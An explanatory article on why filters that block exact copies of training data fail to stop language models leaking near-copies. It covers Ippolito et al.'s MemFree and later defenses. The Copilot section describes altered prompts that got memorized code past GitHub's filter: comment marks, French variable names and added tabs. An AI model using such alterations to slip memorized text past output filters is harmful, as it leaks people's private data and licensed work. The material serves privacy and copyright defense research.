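# Why Blocking Exact Copies of Training Data Does Not Stop Language Models Leaking It: Ippolito et al. (2022)

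## Memorized text and the idea of filtering exact copies

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text. A filter that blocks every exact copy does not stop the leak, because the model can still output a near-copy that reveals the same information. Ippolito et al. (2022) showed this in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, using commercial systems and a filter they built themselves.

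The paper has eight authors, at Google Research, ETH Zurich and Cornell. They posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 31 October 2022 and published it in September 2023 at the International Natural Language Generation Conference (INLG) in Prague, under the slightly longer title *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. Four of them (Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Matthew Jagielski and Katherine Lee) had helped write the definition of memorization that the paper criticizes.

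### How a model comes to repeat its training text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it picks the most probable token each time, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Under sampling, it picks at random, weighted by probability, often from only the 40 most probable tokens.

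The probability of a whole continuation y₁ … yₙ after a prompt p is the product of the single steps:

Pr(y | p) = Pr(y₁ | p) × Pr(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. A 50-token passage has a probability of about one in a million billion if each token has probability 0.5, and about 0.6 if each has probability 0.99. A long passage with a sizeable probability is therefore unusual.

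*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) defines memorization as a model giving unusually high probability to a specific training sequence, which indicates that the model encodes information about that sequence. Extraction is narrower, because the model must also output the memorized sequence when someone prompts it. A model can memorize much more text than people can extract from it. The paper counts 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorized by Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, because the model gave those passages a higher probability than it gave any original passage of a newer book by the same author, which could not have been in the training data. Only 12.3% of the novel would be extracted word for word, with 95% certainty, within 100,000 attempts.

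A filter on outputs can only ever act on extraction. The memorized text stays in the model.

### The exact-match definition and the 50-token test

Most later work builds on the definition of memorization in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020). They recovered over 600 training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2, including one that contained a person's name, address, email, phone and fax numbers. Ippolito and colleagues use a shorter version of the definition, in which a string s is memorized if it is in the training data and some prompt p makes the model output it. The original also requires s to be the model's most likely continuation of p among strings of the same length. It grades memorization by how many training documents contain s, because leaking a string learned from one web page is worse than leaking one learned from thousands.

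The phrase "some prompt" is too broad if taken literally, because a capable model asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues noticed this in 2020 and avoided the problem by prompting only with short prefixes.

To test for memorization, researchers prompt a model with the first part of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the next 50 tokens exactly. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. If the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789" under greedy decoding, the number counts as extractable. In their experiments, 50 tokens came to about 127 characters, or 25 words. The most common version of the test also uses a 50-token prompt. Google still used this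 split, on more than 700,000 training documents, for the audit in *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

Because the tester already has the training data, the test does not measure what an outside attacker could get. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates "discoverable" memorization, which shows up when the prompt is the true training prefix, from "extractable" memorization, which an adversary can reach without the training set. A model's failure to complete a passage is also weak evidence of safety, since a longer prompt might still produce the text. In the 2022 experiments, the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the test passages after 50 tokens of prompt and 65% after 450. The sample deliberately over-represented repeated text.

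### Why researchers chose exact matching

A program can search for exact matches efficiently, even in a training set of trillions of tokens, by sorting every suffix of the set into an index called a suffix array and looking up outputs by binary search. Nasr and colleagues knew of looser definitions but used verbatim matches because they made it possible to work at that scale. Near-copies are harder to search for because there are so many of them. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion strings differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places.

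Checking for exact copies also requires no judgment, because a string is either in the training data or not. And for some secrets, an exact copy is what the attacker wants. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) give this as their reason for studying exact duplicates in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, with social security numbers as the example.

A match can also be a false alarm, and the risk depends on its length. Nasr and colleagues compared news articles written after the largest training sets were collected and found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, excluding quotations. They doubled that figure to 50 to be safe. Cooper and colleagues later measured the error rate by comparing Wikipedia passages in a model's training data with passages from entries written after that data was collected. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced 0.74% of the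 training passages and 0.04% of the others, and that 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data after all. At 10 tokens, the figures were 7.54% and 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was predictable text.

A long exact match is therefore strong evidence that a model has memorized text. If leaking means outputting a string that is in the training data, a developer can try to prevent it by checking each output against the training data and withholding whatever matches. This requires no retraining.

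### Two remedies applied in training

Developers had two other options in 2022, and both act before the model exists.

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data, which helps because repetition causes much of memorization. Kandpal and colleagues found that models generate a sequence that occurs 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found a 61-word sentence repeated more than 60,000 times in one standard web dataset. Models trained on the deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often, with no loss of accuracy.

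But deduplication does not guarantee that a model won't leak the passages that remain. The 2020 attack on GPT-2 had recovered strings that appeared in only one training document. Lee and colleagues also found that exact string matching missed many repeated web pages that differed only in a place name or a date, so they added a second method to find approximate duplicates. Ippolito et al. (2022) make a similar argument about filters that block exact copies.

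Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. It limits how much any single training example can change the trained model. Formally, let M be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one example, and S any set of possible trained models. Then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Small values of ε and δ mean that the model would have been much the same without the example. The usual method caps each example's influence on every model update and adds random noise. The guarantee doesn't depend on matching strings, so it covers near-copies as well as exact ones. It weakens for text that recurs across many examples, because it protects them one at a time.

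Training with differential privacy had serious drawbacks in 2022. Carlini and colleagues listed heavy computation, slow convergence and poor model utility. These drawbacks have since shrunk but not disappeared. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 1 billion parameters with differential privacy from the start (ε ≤ 2, for sequences of 1,024 tokens). They ran the 50-token test on about a million training samples and detected no memorization, even when they allowed small differences. The model performed about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, it scored 11.2, against 39.8 for a non-private Google model of the same size.

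An output filter looks attractive by comparison. Unlike deduplication, it seems to offer a guarantee, and unlike differential privacy, it does not change the model's training.

### Two ways to filter

The simplest filter checks the model's output after it is complete and discards all of it if any part contains a long enough match to the training data. Ippolito and colleagues call this retroactive censoring. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had one such filter, an optional setting that hid suggestions matching public code. Discarding a short code suggestion loses little, but discarding a long answer because of one matching sentence is wasteful.

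The alternative is to filter the text during generation. MemFree, the filter that Ippolito and colleagues built, keeps a list of forbidden n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens from the training data. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether it would complete an n-gram on the list. If so, MemFree rules that token out and the model takes its next choice. The user always gets an answer with no listed n-grams in it.

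Retroactive censoring lets a near-copy through only if the model happens to produce one. Blocking during generation can itself cause near-copies, because a model about to recite a passage may change one token and then continue reciting.

### Measuring how close a near-copy is

Once a copy need not be exact, the question of how close it is needs a number. Ippolito and colleagues use two.

BLEU, a score that originated in machine translation, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a generated text's wording also occurs in a reference text. It calculates the share of single words in the generated text that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, averages the four shares, and marks down outputs that are too short. Replacing every tenth word in a passage of 50 different words with a new one leaves no run of ten words in common with the original. A filter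 on ten-word runs would therefore pass the altered passage, even though its BLEU score is about 0.76.

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Researchers count the edits in characters or in tokens. Since five edits matter more in a short text than in a long one, they often convert the distance to a similarity, 1 − distance / length of the longer text. "My phone number is 555 6789" is one character away from "My phone number is 555-6789". Both strings are 27 characters long, so their similarity is about 0.96, but an exact comparison finds no match.

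### The argument in premises

The case against relying on exact-match filters then goes as follows:

1. A filter can block every exact copy of the training text.
2. Near-copies of the training text still come out.
3. Those near-copies disclose what the exact copies would have disclosed.
4. So an output that passes an exact-match check may still have leaked training data.

The first premise is as favorable to the defender as possible. Ippolito et al. built their own filter so that they could state what it guaranteed. GitHub had described the workings of Copilot's filter only in outline, so if they had tested only that one, a reader could have blamed any leak on a poor implementation.

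The second premise is experimental, and later measurements independently support it. In their paper on near-verbatim extraction, Cooper and colleagues prompted the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%, and two near-copies had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. The likelier near-copy was the greedy output, so the standard test would have recorded no memorization. With a filter that rejected only the exact continuation, at least one output in five would still have been a near-copy. A filter on much shorter runs would probably have caught some of those too, so the length of the run matters a great deal in judging a filter.

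The third premise is the most open to dispute, because it depends on what the text is. If a space replaces the hyphen in the phone number, anyone can still dial it, but changing the last digit, an edit of the same size, connects the caller to a stranger. The argument is stronger for song lyrics, license texts and source code, since a reader recognizes the passage even with a handful of words changed.

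## Altered prompts that got copied text past Copilot's filter

Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. In 2022 it ran on Codex, an OpenAI language model whose training data included code from GitHub, and it sometimes reproduced functions from other people's projects. That June, GitHub let users block suggestions that matched public code. Ippolito and colleagues tested this filter within a few months and got copied code past it, sometimes without trying to.

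### What the filter checked

According to a GitHub FAQ entry, Copilot checked each suggestion and the code around it for "matches or near matches" of about 150 characters with public code on GitHub, ignoring whitespace. If it found one, it did not show the suggestion. *Preview*, a GitHub blog post from November 2022, gives the same threshold but mentions only matches, not near matches.

The surrounding code matters because many suggestions are only a line or two long. A suggestion that short can't contain 150 matching characters, but it can complete a match that began in the code the programmer typed. The 150-character threshold is only a little longer than the passages in the 50-token test of memorization.

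GitHub kept its Copilot filter's algorithm secret, so outsiders could not tell what it counted as a near match. Copilot is therefore an imperfect test of an argument about exact matching, because a filter that really caught near matches would be broader than the kind Ippolito and colleagues criticize. In practice, the filter let through copies with very small differences.

### The fast inverse square root

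Their main example is a well-known function from the source code of the video game *Quake III Arena* that approximates 1/√x, which 3D graphics programs compute constantly. The function reads the bits of a decimal number as an integer, halves that integer, subtracts it from the constant 0x5f3759df, reads the result as a decimal number again, and refines it with one more calculation. Nobody would arrive at that constant by chance, so a model that writes it in this function is reproducing existing code.

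When the prompt was the function's ordinary first line, `float Q_rsqrt( float number )`, the filter worked, and Copilot stopped before the line with the constant. Without spaces and comments, the code up to that point is 105 characters long, and the next three lines would have brought it to 165, so the stop fits GitHub's description of the filter.

Two small changes to the prompt got Copilot to write out the whole calculation. In one, Ippolito and colleagues put "#" at the start, which marks a comment in Python. The Quake function is in C, where "#" does not mark comments, but Copilot still wrote out the entire function with "#" in front of every line. The result isn't valid code, but deleting those marks restores the original word for word.

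In the other prompt, Ippolito et al. used French variable names. Copilot continued in French, writing `nombre` for `number` and `trois_moitie` for `threehalfs`, and reproduced the constant unchanged. Spanish names also got past the filter, as did putting an underscore in front of a variable name.

A search for long exact matches would fail here because the stretches shared with the original are far shorter than 150 characters. In the commented version, a "#" interrupts the match at every line break, and the longest line has 26 characters, not counting spaces. In the French version, the longest shared stretch is about 50 characters.

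The French version also computes something different from the original. Its last line returns `nombre * y`, while the original returns `y`. Multiplying x by 1/√x gives √x, so this function calculates the square root itself, which fits its name in that version, `Q_sqrt`. Copilot still reproduced the rest of the Quake code, including a second refinement step that the game's programmers had commented out.

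Ippolito and colleagues attribute these results to the model's ability to follow a file's style while reproducing a memorized function. French names early in a file make French names likely later, but the model still copies almost everything else from the memorized function. A weaker model might have lost either the style or the function.

Ippolito et al. (2022) call such prompts "honest", which seems right for the ones with French names. A French programmer could easily write such a prompt without knowing the filter exists. It is harder to imagine someone putting Python comment marks in front of C code by accident.

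Ippolito et al. got similar results with quicksort, a standard sorting method. Copilot stopped after the plain prompt, but continued when the prompt had comment marks, underscores, capitalized names or French names. This is weaker evidence of copying, because quicksort is a textbook algorithm that many programmers write in nearly the same way. The comments are stronger evidence. After the French prompt, Copilot added "Trier les éléments séparément avant et après la partition" (sort the elements separately before and after the partition), which looks like a translation of an English comment found in many copies of the function.

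### Near-copies that nobody asked for

Ippolito and colleagues also gave Copilot unaltered passages that occur many times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. Several continuations were near-copies that passed the filter.

One prompt came from the notice that programmers put at the top of a file to release it under the GNU General Public License. Copilot continued the notice with "AS" and "OR" in capitals and a few misspellings. Another came from a list of software components for Amazon's cloud services, which Copilot continued with small mistakes. In a list of network settings, only the spacing differed from the original.

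The spacing case should not have passed the filter, since GitHub had said that the filter ignored whitespace. Ippolito and colleagues suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces and that the filter treated the two differently. They checked by adding a tab to the start of each line of the Quake function, and this also got the function past the filter. So either the filter did not work quite as GitHub described, or GitHub did not count tabs as whitespace.

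The paper describes these cases as Copilot evading its own filter, which suggests intent, but the evidence can be explained without it. Models make small mistakes when they reproduce training data, so if a filter removes the exact copies, users see the ones with mistakes.

The paper's handful of successes on Copilot is enough to prove that the filter could be bypassed, but not to calculate a success rate, because the paper doesn't count the prompts that failed. It also used text that a model was especially likely to have memorized. To estimate how many near-copies an ordinary programmer received, someone would have to sample ordinary use.

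### The same trick on GPT-3 and PaLM

Ippolito and colleagues tested whether models of ordinary English could also recall a text in an altered style. They used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM, with 62 and 540 billion parameters. They treated the training data as unknown and chose texts the models had probably memorized: 42 open-source licenses, 100 famous speeches, 60 monologues, the openings of 77 novels, and the lyrics of hit songs from 2011 and 2021.

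Each prompt was the first 100 words of a text. The models received it in four versions: unchanged, with every space doubled, in lowercase, and in capitals. Ippolito and colleagues then compared the first 50 words of the output with the next 50 words of the real text. They counted the text as memorized if the BLEU score was at least 0.75, a threshold they chose by reading examples. They measured prompts in words because capitalized text breaks into many more tokens, so prompts with equal numbers of tokens would contain different amounts of text.

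For licenses and speeches, the numbers of texts that GPT-3 recalled were as follows.

| Texts | Version of GPT-3 | Unchanged | Double spaces | Lowercase | Capitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licenses (42) | older | 23 | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Licenses (42) | newer | 30 | 25 | 25 | 13 |
| Speeches (100) | older | 20 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| Speeches (100) | newer | 12 | 6 | 11 | 3 |

The older version lost most of its recall when the prompt was in capitals or had double spaces. The newer version lost much less. The two were reportedly the same size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them. With unchanged prompts, however, the newer version reproduced fewer speeches than the older one.

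Recall was lower for the literary texts. With unchanged prompts, the older version recalled 9 of the 77 novel openings and 3 of the 60 monologues, while the newer version recalled 7 and 4. For the songs of 2011, the paper's table lists 11 prompts but 14 memorized texts for the newer version, so at least one number is wrong and the row gives no usable rate. The paper reports the PaLM results only in charts. The larger PaLM recalled much more than the smaller one. Across the models, using capitals was the least effective of the three changes.

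No filter was running in this experiment, so the "unchanged" column includes exact copies that a filter would have caught. The other columns count only how often a model could reproduce a text in another style. A filter that ignored whitespace, as GitHub said Copilot's did, would have caught the copies with doubled spaces, and one that also ignored case would have caught the lowercase and capitalized versions. The Copilot tests are better evidence of whether altered copies get past a filter, because a real filter was on.

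Every text was also public, and most were famous. Models memorize text far more often when it is repeated in their training data, so the result for licenses, 23 out of 42, is weak evidence about whether a model would leak a private email that appears on one web page. Ippolito and colleagues chose public data to limit the harm from demonstrating extraction. For privacy, their tests show only that a way around the filter exists. The tests are more directly relevant to copyright. The makers of Quake released its code under the GNU General Public License, whose conditions also apply to modified versions, so renaming the variables does not remove the obligation to follow them.

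### Would a better filter have caught them?

An obvious fix is to normalize both texts before comparing them. If GitHub had removed all whitespace and converted everything to lowercase, its filter would have caught the copies that differed only in spacing or capitals. Removing comment marks as well would have caught the "#" version of the Quake function.

The French version would still have passed. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from plagiarism detectors for code, which can recognize some rewritten copies. But they argue that developers cannot list every style in advance, and that the problem will get harder as models get better at following unusual ones. Their argument seems right for any filter that relies on a fixed list of changes.

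Looser matching also has costs. When GitHub later extended the system to show the sources of matching code, it had 10 to 20 milliseconds to search billions of files. And some code matches other code for innocent reasons. GitHub's example in 2022 was a line that starts an application in React, a popular library for building web pages:

`const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`

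Thousands of files contain this line because it is the conventional way to do this task. At 65 characters, it is too short to trigger the filter by itself, but a filter with a much lower threshold would block it.

Ippolito and colleagues sent their paper to researchers at GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it. As far as they knew, Copilot was the only product in use that their findings affected.

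### Copilot's filter in 2026

According to GitHub's 2026 documentation, the threshold has not changed, and Copilot compares a suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub. Users can block matches or see them with a reference to the source and any license GitHub finds. GitHub's description of the search no longer mentions near matches or whitespace.

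GitHub refreshes the index every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. The index may also lack code from public repositories that their owners deleted before GitHub built the index, which matters for privacy. Suppose a developer publishes a file with a password in it, a model trains on the file, and the developer then notices the mistake and deletes the repository. After the next refresh, the file may be gone from the index, so the filter could miss it even if the model reproduces it exactly.

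GitHub also reports that fewer than 1% of Copilot's suggestions typically match public code. That figure doesn't show how common near-copies are, because it leaves out any that the search misses.

The blocking option still exists for inline suggestions, the kind that Ippolito and colleagues tested, according to GitHub's *Application card* for that feature. Copilot's newer coding agent, which carries out whole programming tasks, does not support blocking, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026). If a customer has chosen "Block", the agent still uses the matching code and highlights it in the session log.

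GitHub's *Application card* for agents gives the same warning about Copilot's command-line tool and about Spark, which builds web applications from written descriptions. Both may produce matches or near matches despite the "Block" setting, and Spark does not link to the source. A customer who relies on that setting may therefore receive exact copies from these tools even without changing the prompt to use French variable names.

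Nobody appears to have published a retest of the 2022 prompts on the current Copilot. GitHub now uses various models for it, so the old results don't show whether the same prompts would still work on inline suggestions.

Companies also have a legal reason to care about the setting. GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, promise to defend business customers against claims that Copilot's output infringes someone else's intellectual property. According to Microsoft's training page *Explore contractual protections in GitHub Copilot and disabling matching public code*, customers get this protection only if they block matches. But the actual terms, in Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, also let customers allow matches with references, provided they comply with the licenses cited. The training page fits an older version of the terms, *GitHub Offerings*, which excluded customers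 who had not chosen "Block".

A customer who allows matches can comply only with the licenses that the search finds. If the search misses a near-copy, Copilot cites no license for it. The promise covers intellectual property claims, so it doesn't help a person whose private details appear in a suggestion.

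## MemFree: blocking every listed sequence, and what still comes out

Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree because GitHub's filter was secret. MemFree guarantees that no output contains a run of ten tokens that is on its list. To make the list, they needed a model with public training data, so they chose GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile.

MemFree blocks single tokens because discarding an output and generating another fails on strongly memorized text. If a model gives a passage a probability of 99%, nearly every retry produces the same passage, and under greedy decoding every retry does.

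### One decoding step

In one example from the paper, the model had written "The California Department of Fish and", and the most likely next token was "Wildlife". MemFree added "Wildlife" to the last nine tokens and looked up the resulting 10-gram. It was on the list, so MemFree set the probability of "Wildlife" to zero. The next candidate, "Game" (from the agency's former name), also completed a listed 10-gram. The third, "Wild", did not, so the model used it, added "ife", and continued the sentence about the "Department of Fish and Wildife".

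If p is the text so far, MemFree sets the model's score for a token t to −∞ whenever the last nine tokens of p followed by t form a listed 10-gram. A score of −∞ becomes a probability of zero, and the remaining probabilities scale up to sum to one. This works with any way of picking tokens. For example, if the software samples from the 40 most probable tokens, MemFree removes forbidden tokens before the 40 are selected, so there are still 40 to choose from.

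At each step, MemFree needs to check only the 10-gram that ends in the new token, because it checked the others at earlier steps. The preceding nine tokens can belong to the prompt, so MemFree can block even the first token of an answer.

After the model outputs a substitute token, the next nine 10-grams all contain it. Unless one of them is also on the list, MemFree cannot block another token until the tenth after the substitution. A model that returns immediately to the memorized passage therefore has to deviate from it only once every ten tokens.

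### How the list fits in memory

The Pile is about 800 GB of text, too much to search directly at every token. Ippolito and colleagues stored the list of 10-grams in a Bloom filter, a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add a 10-gram, the program uses k hash functions to convert it into k positions in the row, then sets the bits there to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it checks the same k positions. If any bit is 0, the 10-gram is not on the list. If all are 1, it is probably on the list, but other entries may have set those bits. The filter therefore never misses a listed 10-gram, but it sometimes flags one that isn't listed.

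For N entries and a false-alarm rate f, the number of bits is

m = −N ln(f) / (ln 2)²

and the best number of hash functions is (m/N) × ln 2. At f = 1%, this comes to about 9.6 bits per 10-gram, whatever the length of its text, and 7 hash functions. Lookups are fast: 10,000 of them took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

Ippolito and colleagues saved more space by listing only the 10-grams that occur at least ten times in the Pile, since models mostly memorize repeated text. The resulting filter took up 1.6 GB, while one containing every 10-gram in the Pile would have taken 40.5 GB. If both figures assume the same false-alarm rate, the filter's size is proportional to the number of entries, so the list contained about 4% of the distinct 10-grams.

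They chose the length of ten by judgment. Filtering shorter runs would block common phrases more often, while filtering only longer runs would let longer copies through. Even at ten, the filter blocks "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog," although a match that short may not show memorization.

### How perfect the filter was

Ippolito and colleagues ran the 50-token test with greedy decoding on 30,000 passages from the Pile, chosen to vary widely in how often they are repeated. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations exactly without MemFree and 4 with it.

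Those four came from text that occurs fewer than ten times in the Pile and so was not on the list. The claim in Ippolito and colleagues' abstract that the defense "perfectly prevents all verbatim memorization" is true only of listed sequences.

The gap is tiny in this test but could matter a lot for privacy, because a threshold of ten leaves out text such as a home address that appears on a single web page. Such text is less likely to leak, but the 2020 attack on GPT-2 recovered some. Listing every 10-gram would close the gap, and the 40.5 GB filter would fit in an ordinary server's memory. But it would also block any ten-token phrase that appears even once in the training data, so it would interfere with ordinary text much more often.

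Short secrets can leak even with the full list. A phone number can be shorter than ten tokens, and MemFree then blocks it only if the words leading up to it also match the training text. If the model introduces the number slightly differently, it can output the number exactly.

### The near-copies that remained

MemFree reduced copying. With it on, the average BLEU score against the true continuation stayed near 0.6 for all four sizes of GPT-Neo, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters. Without it, the larger models copied more closely. An average of 0.6 still means a lot of shared wording, even on a test set full of repeated passages.

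The 50-word passage with every tenth word replaced shows how little a ten-token filter demands. If each word is one token, no 10-gram survives, but most of the shorter runs that BLEU counts do:

| Length of run | Runs that survive | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 45 of 50 | 0.900 |
| 2 words | 40 of 49 | 0.816 |
| 3 words | 35 of 48 | 0.729 |
| 4 words | 30 of 47 | 0.638 |

The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, (0.900 × 0.816 × 0.729 × 0.638)^(1/4) ≈ 0.76. This is just above 0.75, the threshold Ippolito and colleagues use to count a text as memorized.

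In 6,000 outputs from the largest model, MemFree usually changed fewer than 5 of the 50 tokens. Some of those outputs weren't copying anything, so the count alone doesn't show that most were near-copies. The examples printed in the paper are better evidence of near-copying. In a European list of permitted health claims, "claim" became "claims" and "at least" became "at lest". In a restaurant guide, "French Quarter" became "French quarter". In a table of constants from a program, the only differences were a missing space and one added letter that doesn't change the value.

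In one example involving personal data, the model was writing a web link to an email address when MemFree blocked the colon after "mailto". The model wrote "://" instead, which is wrong for such a link, and then produced an email address. The page concerned a public mailing list, so the address was hardly secret, but the same thing could happen with a private one.

Other substitutions led the model away from the original text. In a scene from a fantasy novel, two blocked words in a line of dialogue led to a conversation the model seems to have invented. When Ippolito and colleagues sampled the closest copies, those with BLEU scores above 0.9, most were repetitive text or lists of numbers that nobody would mind leaking.

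In 0.16% of cases, MemFree raised the similarity to the source by more than 0.1, because the substitute happened to lead the model back toward the training text. The results also held for Pythia, another family of models trained on the Pile, though it produced more near-copies than GPT-Neo and MemFree was slightly less effective on it.

### What the filter costs

Ippolito and colleagues write that MemFree has no observable impact on a model's usefulness, but their table of worst cases is less reassuring. They counted how many reference answers from standard benchmarks contain a 10-gram that the Bloom filter would block. A model using MemFree could not give those answers word for word.

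| Benchmark | Answers long enough to contain a 10-gram | Answers containing a blocked 10-gram | Share of all 10-grams blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BillSum (summaries of US bills) | 100% | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| XSum (one-sentence news summaries) | 99.4% | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about short passages) | 9.8% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| MLSum (German news summaries) | 100% | 58.7% | 2.6% |
| WebNLG (Russian descriptions of facts) | 100% | 99.6% | 42.9% |

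BillSum does badly partly because bill summaries have to name laws, and "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974" takes up most of ten tokens. Russian and German do badly because GPT-Neo's vocabulary comes from English text and splits words in other languages into more pieces, so ten tokens cover fewer words.

SQuAD's 1.1% is low mainly because its answers are short. Among answers long enough to contain a 10-gram, about one in nine contains a blocked one. The table isn't quite a worst case, because it leaves out 10-grams that start in the prompt and end in the answer, which MemFree also checks.

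Some of the blocking comes from false alarms and would be easy to avoid. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an output of 50 tokens has roughly a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if it copies nothing. False alarms probably account for about a third of the blocked 10-grams in BillSum and more than half of those in XSum. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would require 14.4 bits per entry instead of 9.6, enlarging the filter from 1.6 GB to about 2.4 GB. Ippolito and colleagues also suggest using longer n-grams, or leaving out sources that a model may freely copy, such as legal documents.

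The table doesn't measure how much worse the filter makes a model's answers, since a summary with one odd word may still be a good one. Later researchers did run benchmarks with the filter on.

### The 2024 takedown benchmark

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared eight ways to stop a model from reproducing texts on a copyright owner's blocklist. They further trained Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model on news articles until it had memorized them, then applied each method. They summarized each method's performance as a win rate, the probability that it beats another randomly chosen method on a random example and a random similarity measure. MemFree's win rate was 24.8%, compared with 19.6% for no defense and 54.1% for a simple instruction not to violate copyright.

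MemFree did better when the article was in the prompt, as it is after a chatbot looks something up, winning 45.7% of comparisons against 25.4% with no defense. Both results are for a list of 6-grams, which is stricter than the original 10-grams. In a separate comparison with the article in the prompt, MemFree's win rate fell from 63.0% to 48.4% with 12-grams and 43.0% with 24-grams.

MemFree's low score is partly due to the choice of measures. It did well on the longest exact match, but most of the eight measures count near-copies, and it did little to reduce those. The examples contain typos and missing spaces like those in GPT-Neo's outputs, and some of the changes made the text false. "The 2008 Atlantic hurricane season" became "The 200 Atlantic hurricane season", and in a sum that was not copied from anything, $8,000 plus $4,000 came to "$12,00". On questions about the blocklisted articles,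 accuracy fell from 40.5 to 36.2 out of 100, while scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change.

Some outputs were paraphrases rather than near-copies. For an article about maternal mortality in Peru, MemFree cut the longest run of words shared with the original from 139 to 4, but the output still had much the same content.

### BloomScrub: rewriting the copied parts

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, found the same weakness when they tested MemFree on a Llama 3.1 model they had trained on newspaper articles. On *New York Times* articles, MemFree cut the longest copied run from 542 characters to 73. But it barely increased the Levenshtein distance between the output and the source, because most of the text stayed the same.

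Their own method, BloomScrub, lets the model finish its answer first. It then uses a Bloom filter of 25-character runs to find copied text, and merges overlapping matches into longer quotes. If a quote exceeds a set length, such as 50 characters, the program gives a second language model the answer and a list of its quotes, and tells it to rewrite them. The program checks the new version and repeats the process if long quotes remain. If some are still there after a fixed number of rounds, it can refuse to answer.

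The guarantee depends on the refusal. Without it, 10.9% of answers based on the *Times* articles still contained a quote of more than 50 characters. Adding it reduced that to zero but lowered relevance from 2.9 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Some of the quotes that remain after rewriting are harmless. For example, "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is over 50 characters long and can't easily be rephrased.

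BloomScrub moved the text further from its source than MemFree did, probably because its second model can rewrite a whole sentence, while MemFree can only swap a token. But Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only verbatim quotes, so a close paraphrase passes the check.

In *CopyShield*, Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared three other defenses and concluded that selectively suppressing paraphrase is still an open challenge. The defense that let the least through did so mostly by refusing to answer, blocking 84% of the questions meant to draw out a retelling of a book's events.

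### Anchored Decoding: staying close to a safer model

He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, dropped the list altogether. Their method uses two models. The "risky" one is a capable model that may have memorized copyrighted text, and the "safe" one is a weaker model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method picks the distribution p\* that is closest to the risky model's distribution p_r, while staying within a budget k of the safe model's distribution p_s:

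minimize KL(p\* ‖ p_r) subject to KL(p\* ‖ p_s) ≤ k

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and is zero if they are identical. The solution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, with more weight on the safe model when the budget is tight. Unused budget carries over to later steps. If the risky model assigns the prompt a much higher probability than the safe model does, which suggests memorization, the output starts with a budget debt and has to follow the safe model at first.

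The step budgets add up to a limit K on the whole output, which covers near-copies as well as exact copies. Suppose the safe model would write a certain passage, or anything close to it, with a total probability of 1 in 10⁵⁰. With K = 10, the combined model can do so with a probability of at most about 9%. With K above 115, the limit allows any probability.

He et al. compared the methods on passages from 16 copyrighted novels. The target was to close 75% of the gap in copying between the risky model and the safe one. MemFree met it for one of six pairs of models, and Anchored Decoding met it for all six. In the pair where both succeeded, 37% of the factual claims in MemFree's output were correct, against 53% for Anchored Decoding, and MemFree scored 3.2 out of 5 for fluency, against 4.0. Anchored Decoding slowed generation by about 10% in that pair.

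The comparison is somewhat unfair to MemFree. Its list contained only the passage that a search ranked most relevant to the prompt, so if the search returned the wrong passage, MemFree had nothing useful to block. The six pairs also cover only three risky models, each compared with two safe ones. On Llama 3.1 70B, MemFree reached the mark against one safe model but not the other.

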